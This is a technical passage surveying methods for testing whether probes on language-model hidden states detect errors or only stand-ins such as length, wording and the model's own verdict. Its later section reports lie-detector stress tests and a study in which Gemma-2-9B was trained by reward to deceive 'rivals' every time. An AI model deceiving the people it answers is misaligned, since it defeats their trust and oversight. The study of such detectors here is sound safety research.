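On Mistral, average length outperforms every other measure except semantic entropy. The standard deviation of length is a less clean measure because answers that differ in length usually differ in content too, so it is partly a crude measure of uncertainty.

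The paper suggests that some sophisticated methods may mainly detect length. Eigenscore's correlation with length is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. This is plausible for Mistral, since Eigenscore and the length of one answer have almost the same AUROC. For Llama, Eigenscore's AUROC is 0.08 higher than length's, so it probably measures something else as well. Perplexity correlates with length at 0.84 for Llama but −0.42 for Mistral, so length can't explain its success on both.

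Length can also affect the labels. Many earlier studies counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, was at least 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris," one word in six matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and the score is 2/7, or 0.29. The answer is right, but these studies would label it a hallucination. A detector that uses only length would get credit for agreeing with that label.

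The choice of labels makes a large difference to the results. On one dataset of Google search questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini's labels. Repeating the sentences in each answer four times, which adds no new claims, raised the AUROC with ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964. None of the detectors in these tests was a trained probe, but training a probe on ROUGE labels would reward it for learning length.

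Response length helps detect hallucinations only when it varies. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret chest X-rays, reports an AUROC of 0.78 for length overall but 0.45 on targeted questions, whose answers are all short. Hallucinations were also more common in the shortest fifth of responses than in the next fifth (59% against 35%), so the rate didn't rise steadily with length. This was largely because of one model that wrote short answers. Pooling several models can therefore hide or create a length effect.

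### Comparing answers of similar length

The usual remedy is stratification, which means sorting the answers into groups of similar length and computing the AUROC within each group, so that pairs from different groups no longer count. In the example of easy and hard problems, the noise detector's AUROC drops from 0.64 to 0.5 in both groups, as it should.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, applied this check to responses from RAGTruth, in which models summarize documents or answer questions about them. They split the responses into five equal groups by length. For Llama-2-13B, the share of responses containing a hallucination rose from 0.27 in the shortest group to 0.85 in the longest. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 45 or so uncertainty measures they tried on those responses.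 Within each length group, its AUROC was much lower, averaging only 0.54 to 0.57.

These figures are consistent with each other, given the method. If the hallucination rate rises in even steps from 0.27 to 0.85, knowing only which group a response belongs to gives an AUROC of about 0.74. Nearly all the information in the token count is therefore information about the group, and stratifying removes it. A score near chance within groups means that the groups are narrow enough to test whether another detector does more than measure length, not that length was unimportant.

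Some detectors failed that test. The negative log probability of the whole response, a simple uncertainty measure that grows with every token, had an AUROC of 0.63 on Llama-2-13B. Perplexity, which averages the same token probabilities, had an AUROC of only 0.35. Within the length groups, the unaveraged measure was near or below chance on both Llama models, so its apparent success there came mostly from length. On Mistral-7B, its AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five groups, so length doesn't fully explain its success on that model.

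Agnimo and colleagues point out that responses within a length group still vary in length. Pairing answers that differ in length by at most, say, 5% is stricter, but it may leave the longest wrong answers without a partner. Rathmayr and colleagues used ten groups for their check on RAGTruth, and their probe lost little performance.

Another approach is to measure how closely a detector's score follows length among answers that are equally correct. *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a detector based on the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. For Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions, removing the linear effect of correctness from both confidence and length shrank their correlation from −0.16 to −0.02. On TriviaQA, the correlation shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18, so some dependence on length remained. A detector that measured only length would keep a perfect correlation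 under this adjustment, so the result rules out length as the main source of this detector's scores.

Controlling for length can unfairly lower a detector's measured performance when the label itself depends on length. In RAGTruth, the label marks whether a response contains any hallucination. If each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, 23% of five-claim responses contain at least one unsupported claim, compared with 64% of 20-claim responses. A detector should therefore give the longer response a higher score, though this doesn't help locate the mistake. Scoring each claim separately avoids this issue. For mathematics, the fairest comparison is between right and wrong solutions of similar length to the same problem.

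### Hedges, stock phrases and answer format

Texts of equal length can still differ in wording. A model may write "approximately" or "it is believed" more often when its claim is shaky. It may also fill gaps with stock details, such as a plausible journal name and a round number of participants, especially when the prompt demands as many specifics as possible, as Obeso and colleagues' prompts did. In mathematics, a solution that ends without a final answer is almost certainly wrong, and a detector could recognize this without following the algebra.

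Each cue can be weak. If a phrase occurs in 30% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, checking for it gives an AUROC of 0.6. If five such phrases are independent, counting how many occur gives 0.78. A linear probe with thousands of weights can easily combine that many cues.

Such cues can explain transfer only if they occur in both domains. Hedges are the best candidate, since "approximately" or "let me check that again" could appear in a biography or a proof. Stock citations are a poor candidate because they are less likely to appear in both. But no published study seems to have measured how much of the mathematics result could be explained by hedges or formatting.

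Format affects detection in other ways. *The Illusion of Progress* found that adding five example answers to the prompt raised the average AUROC of one entropy measure on Llama from 0.617 to 0.759. The examples made the answers more uniform, though they may also have changed which questions the model got right. If formatting alone can change a score that much, we can't learn much about kinds of mistake by comparing datasets with different formats.

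Several tests can detect a reliance on wording. Each rules out only some explanations:

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A text-only classifier does much worse than the detector | Cues that this classifier can learn | Cues that need a better reader |
| A probe on an early layer does much worse | Individual words | Tone and phrasing, which later layers work out |
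| Scores stay the same after paraphrasing | The wording that changed | Length, topic and uncertainty |
| The probe cannot learn random labels | Memorization by a powerful probe | Anything that accompanies mistakes |
| The probe cannot learn labels shuffled among texts of equal length | Length | Every other cue |

A text-only classifier uses the words but not the hidden states. The simplest version counts words and ignores their order. To test transfer, researchers would train it on the same labelled biographies and court cases as the detector, then run it on the mathematics solutions. If it did nearly as well as the detector, hidden states would be unnecessary to explain the result. Its failure would not show that they are necessary, because a more capable text classifier might still succeed.

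At the first layer, a hidden state encodes little more than the identity of its token, so a detector that works as well there as in later layers is probably responding to particular words. Working only in the middle layers is weaker evidence that a detector doesn't rely on surface cues. It could still be responding to tone, because a model has to combine several words to represent that a sentence sounds evasive.

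### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different worry, that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself from almost any set of vectors. They studied probes for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, an early language model. Their control task randomly gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so the probe has to memorize the tags word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

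| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on real tags, but the network can learn an arbitrary list of word labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. Hewitt and Liang also found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is the reason for using early layers to test for word cues.

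*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control's assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A representation that keeps words clearly apart makes any labelling of them easier to learn. The paper's prompting-based method reached 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence suggested otherwise.

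Control tasks test for memorization, which is the least pressing concern when a probe transfers between kinds of mistake. A probe that had only memorized which names in its training data were invented could not use that to detect mistakes in algebra.

A shuffled-label control is more useful when it preserves a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* did this for position, because states from early in a chain of reasoning belonged to the successful class more often than later ones. It shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. This preserves the success rate at each position, so a probe that uses only position should do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 of the paper's main probes did better on the real labels, so position alone can't explain their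 performance. The average margin was 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The same design would work for an error detector. Shuffling the labels "mistaken" and "correct" among answers of equal length would show how much a probe can gain from length, and shuffling them among answers with the same number of hedges would show how much it can gain from hedging. The method covers only cues that someone has thought of, and it misses the effect of any variation within a group.

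### When the wording changes and the truth does not

In a paraphrase test, researchers reword a claim without changing its meaning and run the detector again. They can also change whether the claim is true with as little rewording as possible, for instance by replacing one date. A detector of unsupported claims should give about the same result after the first change and a different result after the second.

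Haller and colleagues come closest to the first kind of test by using typos, translations and reordered sentences. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a fall in AUROC means that the truth of the altered statements had become harder to read from the hidden states, not that an old probe had failed to generalize.

The signal weakened on all four datasets with both linear and nonlinear probes, although how quickly varied a great deal between the ten models tested. It also weakened when the researchers asked the model directly whether a statement was true, so the problem isn't confined to probes. The problem also affected facts the models had learned. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their original form, the signal weakened about as fast as on the full set.

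Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow knowledge that relies on superficial resemblance to their training data. The results with typos could also mean that a model doesn't recognize a misspelled name. If it can't identify which city a sentence is about, it can't represent whether the sentence is true. This objection applies less to reordering the words, but that also makes a sentence harder to parse. Ordinary paraphrases would be the fairest test, but the researchers say it is hard to automatically produce ones that keep the meaning and differ enough from familiar text.

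Nonlinear probes trained on negated statements separated true from false as well as those trained on the original statements. So when probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones, the information is probably still present, but in a different direction from the one they learned. The same may be true when an error detector fails to transfer.

Because the probes were retrained each time, the results don't show whether a fixed detector would raise false alarms on oddly worded truths. Testing that would require running the detector trained on invented entities, with its weights fixed, on the same correct solution written in several styles. If its score changed as much between styles as it does between right and wrong solutions, wording would be a serious explanation for the mathematics result.

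### Letting another model read the text

The second-reader test checks whether a detector needs the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Researchers give the same text to a second model, train a probe on that model's hidden states, and compare the probe with the original detector. If the probe does equally well, the signal comes from the text or from the second model's knowledge. It can't depend on anything found only in the first model, such as how close that model came to choosing another word.

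A second reader can succeed without relying on superficial cues. For example, a model that has learned the capital of Australia can spot a false claim about it in anyone's writing. Success is also compatible with the shared-representation account, since the second reader could have its own representation of unsupported claims. The detectors of Obeso and colleagues passed a version of this test on factual text, performing nearly as well when other models did the writing.

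Ashuach and colleagues ran the most careful version of this test, though their probes used only the question to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from three factual and two mathematics datasets. For each model, they compared a probe on its own hidden states with probes on the other two models and on an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but doesn't answer questions.

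On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage. In mathematics, even the embedding model did as well. But the answering models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe could therefore do well by detecting that the second model would succeed, since the first usually would too.

To remove this shortcut, the team trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table gives the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model. These results come from a version of the experiment that added a fourth, larger model.

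| Answering model | TriviaQA, average over layers | TriviaQA, best layer | MATH, average over layers | MATH, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.034 | +0.081 | −0.010 | +0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.018 | +0.030 | −0.011 | −0.007 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.015 | +0.039 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +0.022 | +0.012 | −0.009 | +0.001 |

The advantage of about 5% that Ashuach and colleagues report for facts is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score. The layer-averaged gains in AUROC on TriviaQA are only 0.015 to 0.034, though all four are statistically significant. The gap was near zero in the first layers and grew from about layer 10 or 15 onwards, which fits the idea that other models lack information about whether a model has succeeded in recalling a fact. In mathematics, there was no consistent advantage at any depth.

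The published figures also show that other models could predict most of what Gemma's own probe could predict on TriviaQA. Gemma's gain of 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance from the best other model's AUROC to 1, so that distance is 0.034/0.068 = 0.50. The other model's probe therefore had an AUROC of about 0.50, and Gemma's own probe had about 0.53. On the full test set, the same calculation gives about 0.75 for Gemma's own probe.

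Even the small gain may overstate how useful private information is. A probe on the second model's states will have learned that signs of the second model's success predict the first model's success. On questions where the two disagree, those signs always point the wrong way, so the probe is misled as well as deprived of a clue. This effect still requires a private signal in at least one of the models, so the qualitative conclusion stands.

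Ashuach and colleagues then reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses" followed by a list, and trained probes on the model's hidden states for this stripped text. The probes kept 75% of the above-chance performance on TriviaQA and 76% on MATH, but none on GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, where the AUROC was 0.49. They suggest that words such as "eigenvalue" indicate how hard a MATH problem is, while "savings account" gives little indication of the steps in a word problem.

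This matters for the original transfer result because Obeso and colleagues used the MATH dataset. A solution repeats the vocabulary of its problem, so a detector could rank solutions partly by topic. To do this, it must have learned from names and dates that advanced vocabulary goes with mistakes, which is possible because many of the training prompts covered technical subjects. Comparing solutions to the same problem would control for topic as well as difficulty.

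A separate model can also judge the finished text. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, studied agents that fill in details the user never gave, such as the date of a flight. They compared three detectors: a linear probe on the agent's hidden states, a separate model of similar size fine-tuned to judge the conversation from its text, and a LoRA adapter on the agent itself. For an agent built on Qwen3-4B, moving to unfamiliar tasks lowered the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.616 for the probe, from 0.915 to 0.884 for the text judge, and from 0.966 to 0.925 for the adapter.

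Vijayvargiya and Lokesh take the adapter's lead over the judge as evidence that internal access helps. But the judge is a different model, so the lead could partly be due to one model suiting the task better. With a Llama-based agent on unfamiliar tasks, the adapter led by only 0.649 to 0.630, well within the margin of error. The text judge's lead over the linear probe is much larger in every comparison, although the probe's test left out one class of error that the others faced. A model that reads text well should do well here, because the label depends entirely on whether the user mentioned the date. Mathematical mistakes are similar, since any model able to check the working can find the evidence in the text.

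## Cases where correctness and its substitutes disagree

A detector that passes the controls for length and wording might still be detecting self-judgement, the model's own assessment of whether its answer is correct. That assessment can predict errors fairly well. A model can also assess a sum as easily as a name, so self-judgement could explain why a detector trained on errors in one also catches errors in the other.

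Ordinary test sets can't rule this out. Suppose a model writes 100 answers and then judges each one:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong | 10 | 40 |

A detector that flags whatever the model rejects classifies 85 of the 100 answers correctly. Its AUROC is also 0.85, about what the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues scored on mathematics. A detector that responds only to correctness but errs at random on 15% of answers would also classify about 85 correctly. The two can be told apart on the 15 answers the model misjudges, where the self-judgement detector is always wrong and the noisy correctness detector is right on about 13.

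Those 15 are conflict cases, items on which two explanations of a detector's score predict opposite results. A bigger test set with the same proportions would estimate the 85% more precisely, but distinguishing the two explanations would still require scoring the conflict cases separately.

A question's date can also act as a substitute for correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that combine easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ended. Nearly all the correct answers are to the older questions, so a probe can succeed by detecting mentions of 2025. The paper's remedy is to add obscure older questions that the model still gets wrong.

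### Mathematics problems and film casts

Lu built an experiment around conflict cases. Four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered 5,549 mathematics problems and 17,856 questions about who played a given character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. If it gave at least one right and one wrong answer, Lu picked one of each and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept the pair only if both replies were fairly confident, with a probability of "Yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3.

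Every answer then belongs to one of four cells:

| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

Lu recorded the hidden state at the last token of each answer, before the model had seen the request for a verdict, and averaged the states in each cell. Writing μ for these averages, the two directions are:

self-judgement direction = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

correctness direction = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

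The first formula compares endorsed answers with rejected ones, separately among correct and wrong answers, so correctness cancels out. The second compares correct answers with wrong ones while holding the verdict fixed. An ordinary probe holds neither fixed, so if most of its training answers come from cells A and D, the difference it learns is close to μ_A − μ_D, which is exactly the sum of the two directions.

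Both directions point towards the better answer, so a high score means "endorsed" or "correct", the reverse of an error detector's score. Lu fitted the directions on one subject and tested them on the conflict cases from the other subject. The table gives each direction's AUROC for the property it is named after, averaged over the middle and later layers.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction |
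|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics → films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | mathematics → films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films → mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | mathematics → films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films → mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | mathematics → films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | films → mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 |

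The self-judgement direction transfers every time, and the correctness direction always scores below 0.5. Lu also tried the usual method of subtracting the average wrong answer from the average correct one, without using the verdicts. This direction gave the wrong but endorsed answer the higher score in 57 to 87% of conflict pairs, depending on the model and subject.

The correctness direction mostly failed even within a single subject, so transfer is only part of the problem. On held-out questions it beat chance in one of eight combinations, Llama on mathematics, where it scored 0.693. When Lu moved that direction to films, it scored 0.222, the study's clearest case of a correctness direction that works in one subject and fails in another.

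Length doesn't explain the pattern. In Llama's mathematics answers, the two kinds of conflict case differed in length by 1.2 standard deviations. With directions from films, the gap between the two AUROCs grew from 0.14 to 0.42 after Lu matched the cases on length. For OLMo, the same matching shrank the gap from 0.33 to 0.20, the smallest of the eight gaps. Removing the linear effects of length and average log probability from the scores left gaps of 0.18 to 0.75. Gaps from shuffled labels and random directions averaged about zero.

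The pattern also held on MMLU and TruthfulQA, where Lu supplied the answers without fitting anything new. The self-judgement direction scored between 0.54 and 0.82, and the correctness direction between 0.21 and 0.49. A tendency to say "Yes" could have produced this gap, so Lu had the models reply with the letters X and Y and averaged over both ways of assigning meanings to the letters. The self-judgement direction still scored higher in all 16 tests, although the confidence interval for the gap included zero in four of them.

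### How a mixed direction falls below chance

In the conflict cases, the model rejects every correct answer and endorses every wrong one. The labels for correctness and self-judgement are therefore exact opposites, so a score with an AUROC of 0.833 for self-judgement must have an AUROC of 0.167 for correctness. The low value does not by itself show that the model mistakes correct answers for wrong ones. If a direction responds to both properties, they shift its score in opposite directions, and the larger effect determines the net shift.

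Suppose each hidden state is a pair of numbers. Being correct moves a state by (0.5, 0.5) from the overall average, and being wrong moves it by (-0.5, -0.5). Endorsing the answer moves the state by (1.5, 0), and rejecting the answer moves it by (-1.5, 0). Lu's formulas then give (1, 1) for correctness and (3, 0) for self-judgement.

| Cell | Average state | Score along (3, 0) | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (0, 1) |
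|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, endorsed | (2, 0.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, rejected | (−1, 0.5) | −3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, endorsed | (1, −0.5) | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, rejected | (−2, −0.5) | −6 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The correctness direction, (1, 1), ranks the wrong but endorsed answer above the correct but rejected one, because endorsement also moves states along it. If the states vary around their averages with a standard deviation of one in every direction, its AUROC for correctness on the conflict cases is 0.31. The sum of the two directions, (4, 1), does worse, at 0.11. Endorsement does not move states along (0, 1), which scores 0.76. A linear detector could therefore read correctness from these states even though Lu's correctness direction fails on them.

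This is a serious limit on the result, because Lu's directions are plain differences between averages. In the example, a probe that also adjusts for how the states vary would score 0.60 if it trained on equal numbers from the four cells, but 0.22 if it trained on the first table's mix of 45, 5, 10 and 40. Training on ordinary answers teaches the probe to rely on self-judgement, because self-judgement is usually right.

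Some of Lu's figures suggest that the real models resemble the example. One analysis used all four cells and compared answers to the same question. With the verdict held fixed, the transferred correctness direction gave correct answers higher scores on average in all eight transfers, but the verdict affected the score two to four times as much as correctness did. So the direction carries some information about correctness, but its scores depend more on self-judgement.

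### Endorsing everything or nothing

The sample is unusual because it contains only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and only verdicts the model was fairly sure of. Those verdicts were right for 55 to 75% of the retained answers, depending on the model and subject. Larger models may judge their own answers better, which would leave fewer conflicts and perhaps a different balance between the two directions.

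The supplement to Lu's paper also reports 12,438 pairs of answers across all models and subjects. The model gave both answers the same verdict in 68% of pairs, and when the verdicts differed, it endorsed the right answer 90% of the time. Most conflict cases therefore come from questions where the model endorsed both a right and a wrong answer, or rejected both. A correct but rejected answer and a wrong but endorsed one usually belong to different questions, so a direction could separate them by tracking the kind of question on which the model tends to endorse its own answers. The within-question analysis is less vulnerable to this problem than the headline AUROCs.

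A model can also appear to approve everything because of how researchers turn its verdict into a label. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the model answered "YES" every time. From these answers alone, the model seems unable to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, and all 600 invalid conclusions would count as wrong but endorsed. But its score for "YES" usually exceeded its score for "NO" by more when the conclusion was valid (AUROC 0.887). Moving the cutoff on this difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without changing the model.

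Llama rejected two-thirds of its correct film answers in Lu's sample, which could partly be due to a badly placed cutoff of this kind. A more robust definition of conflict would avoid cutoffs. It would compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question and count a conflict when the model leans further towards "Yes" for the wrong one.

Villuri and colleagues also found that hidden states contain slightly more information than the model's verdict. A linear probe, tested on kinds of argument it hadn't trained on, scored 0.964 on the smallest model, compared with 0.887 for the margin. The advantage shrank to about 0.01 in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. On the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged, the probe gave the right verdict 63% of the time, while a detector that copied the model's verdict would always have been wrong.

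This fits earlier work on factual questions. *Inside-Out* (2025) says that a model has hidden knowledge when some function of its internal computations ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of its token probabilities. Villuri and colleagues cite its estimate of a 40% relative gap. A trained probe can therefore probably read more than the model's self-judgement, at least as measured from outside. Neither study tests whether the extra information transfers from facts to mathematics.

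### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

Conflict cases can test other substitutes as well. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected linear probes from earlier work on truth and deception and tested them on three sets of examples in which the true answer loses on some other count:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt shows a quiz that awards points for false answers, and by the final round the model is almost certain to answer falsely.
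- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but need not say so. The answer "42" is true and "13" matches her belief.
- **Compliance.** The instructions require square brackets. Asked for 7 + 6, one answer is "(13)" and the other is "[11]".

The team also had three models play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who insists the Sun orbits the Earth. In the easier version, true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones follow the character's prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the harder version, both follow the character's prompt. The table shows how well some probes ranked true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

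| What the probe trained on | Characters, separate prompts | Characters, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts following instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
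| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The team's new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test. The compliance test was the hardest. All but one scored below 0.4 on it, and the exception ranked answers backwards on the persona-belief test. The usual evaluation would have missed these failures because the probes score reasonably well when the prompts differ.

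von Klinski and colleagues repaired the probe by putting conflict cases into its training data. They added questions for which the system prompt demands the factually wrong answer, then labelled both possible answers by their truth. Without those questions, nearly the same training set gave 0.105 on compliance.

The new probe also transferred from facts to arithmetic. It was trained on city locations, Spanish word meanings and chemical symbols, yet it perfectly separated right arithmetic answers from wrong ones, even when the wrong answer was the one that followed the instructions. Neither compliance nor the other two substitutes can explain this.

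Self-judgement can still explain the result. The sums are trivial for a 70-billion-parameter model, which would surely reject 11 as the answer to 7 + 6. The team also defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default answer, and it dropped questions where that answer was wrong, so truth and the model's own opinion give the same labels. The test includes nothing like Lu's wrong answers that the model believes.

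A probe that passes these three tests may still have other confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three but only 0.171 on the characters with a shared prompt. The team concludes that it probably hasn't identified every confound.

### Training data with no conflicts at all

*The Truth Was Never Gone* examines the extreme case, in which two labels agree on every training example. In its game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore always the same with an ally, which the paper calls perfect aliasing, and always opposite with a rival.

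The paper used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it deceived rivals every time. A probe trained to read the true bit in conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the final layer. Because the prescribed answer to rivals is always the opposite of the true bit, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true bit from the same hidden states with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

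The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled examples of deception, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe could be reading a retained copy. Another version of the test therefore required the model to compute the bit by comparing two quantities. In one Gemma model, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which is hard to explain by copying alone. Two tests on Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.87 and 0.96.

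A perfect match between two labels in training doesn't determine which one a probe will follow when they differ. Two models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, yet the probes trained on allies still recovered the true bit fairly well, at 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, two probes for Llama were both perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but one scored 0.080 on rivals and the other 0.986.

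The same uncertainty applies in a milder form to an entity detector, because a high score on held-out biographies can't show what its output will depend on in mathematics.

### Conflict cases for names and sums

No published study seems to have run this kind of test on a detector trained on invented names. The first step would be to sample many solutions to each mathematics problem, ask the model for a verdict on each, and run the existing detector on them with its weights fixed. Comparing solutions to the same problem can reveal a signal that pooled results hide. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in the reasoning added little across questions to a baseline that included difficulty, but they could still separate two answers to the same question.

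A detector of unsupported claims should give the wrong solution the higher error score in every row below. In each row, correctness conflicts with a different substitute.

| Wrong solution | Correct solution | Substitute that would give the correct solution the higher error score |
|---|---|---|
| The model endorses it | The model rejects it | Self-judgement |
| Most samples reach the same answer, with high token probabilities | Few samples reach the same answer, with low token probabilities | Uncertainty |
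| Ends in a familiar number, such as 18 | Ends in an odd one, such as 347/19 | Unfamiliarity |
| Short and confidently worded | Long and full of hedges | Length or wording |
| Follows the requested format | Breaks it | Non-compliance |

The two solutions in a row should be as similar as possible on the other substitutes. Otherwise uncertainty could explain a result in the first row, since a model is probably more likely to reject an answer it rarely gives.

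In one task, Villuri and colleagues removed clues from the answer itself. They had a model check where an ant would end up after a series of moves, and made every false position the true endpoint of another path. A probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500. Mathematics answers could be swapped between problems in the same way, so that each number is right once and wrong once. The model wouldn't have written those answers, so this test would supplement the one on its own solutions rather than replace it.

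The detector needs the same test on names, using invented citations that the model endorses and true details that it rejects. If the detector follows the facts for names but the model's verdict for sums, then self-judgement is probably the part that transferred. If it follows the verdict for both, the shared-representation account would need rewording to say that the model has a common representation of how acceptable it finds its own claims, but not of whether anything supports them.

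When the two Llama models judged their own long texts, their AUROCs were at most 0.68, while the linear probes of Obeso and colleagues reached 0.87 and 0.89 on LongFact++. Unless asking a model is a very poor way to find out how it judges its own claims, the detector must be using more than self-judgement for names. It could still depend on self-judgement in mathematics.

A score near 0.5 on the conflict cases could mean that the detector responds to neither property or that it responds to both about equally. Scoring all four cells would distinguish the two, because a detector that responds to both should still rank wrong and rejected answers far above correct and endorsed ones.

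Training a new probe on the conflict cases alone is a poor way to resolve an unclear result, because the probe could score perfectly just by reversing the model's verdict. Ashuach and colleagues avoided a similar problem by reserving their disagreement cases for testing.

Annotation errors are especially harmful here because they create false conflicts. Suppose that 5% of the correctness labels in the first table are wrong, regardless of the model's verdict. Two of the 40 wrong, rejected answers would then be labeled correct and make up about 30% of the correct, rejected cell, which was already small. At 16%, the rate at which the human annotator disagreed with Claude's labels on 50 entity spans, the share would be about 60%. A detector that tracked the facts perfectly would then seem to fail on most of the cell, so people would have to check the conflict cases involving names by hand.

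The test also needs enough conflict cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives the minimum number of items as N ≥ n/(1 − p), where n is the number of conflict cases required and p is the share of items that aren't conflicts of that kind. If 5% of answers are correct but rejected, collecting 25 of them takes at least 500 answers. The 500 mathematics problems that Obeso and colleagues used would then supply about 25 correct but rejected solutions and 50 wrong but endorsed ones. With that many cases, an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.07. That is small enough to distinguish a detector that mostly tracks correctness from one that mostly tracks the verdict, but too large to measure a more even mixture of the two.

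## Interventions on the detector's direction

Conflict cases can show what a detector's score tracks, but not whether the model uses the same information when it writes. The score could track that information even if changing the model's activations along the detector's direction had no effect on its output.

Removing the component of the hidden states along w always disables a linear detector, because every item then gets the same score. To learn whether the model also uses this direction, researchers have to change the hidden states while the model runs and see what it writes.

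A detector can depend on something the model ignores. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, where a hidden state has two entries that are always equal and the rest of the model uses only the second. A probe on the first entry predicts the output perfectly, but changing that entry doesn't affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar result in a vision model that counts objects. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the object tokens, but changing those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing the object tokens flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

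### Ablation, patching and steering

In each of these interventions, researchers run the model up to a chosen layer and token, change the hidden state there, and run the later layers from the changed state. They then compare the output with that of an unchanged run.

Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and h = (2, 1, 3), so w·h = 2. Ablation removes the part of h along w. Patching replaces that part with the corresponding part from another run, such as one with a correct answer where w·h = −1. Steering adds a fixed multiple of w to h, here 5w.

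| Intervention | Rule | New state | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (w·h)w | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 2 |
| Patching | h + (−1 − w·h)w | (0.2, −1.4, 3) | 3 |
| Steering | h + 5w | (5, 5, 3) | 5 |

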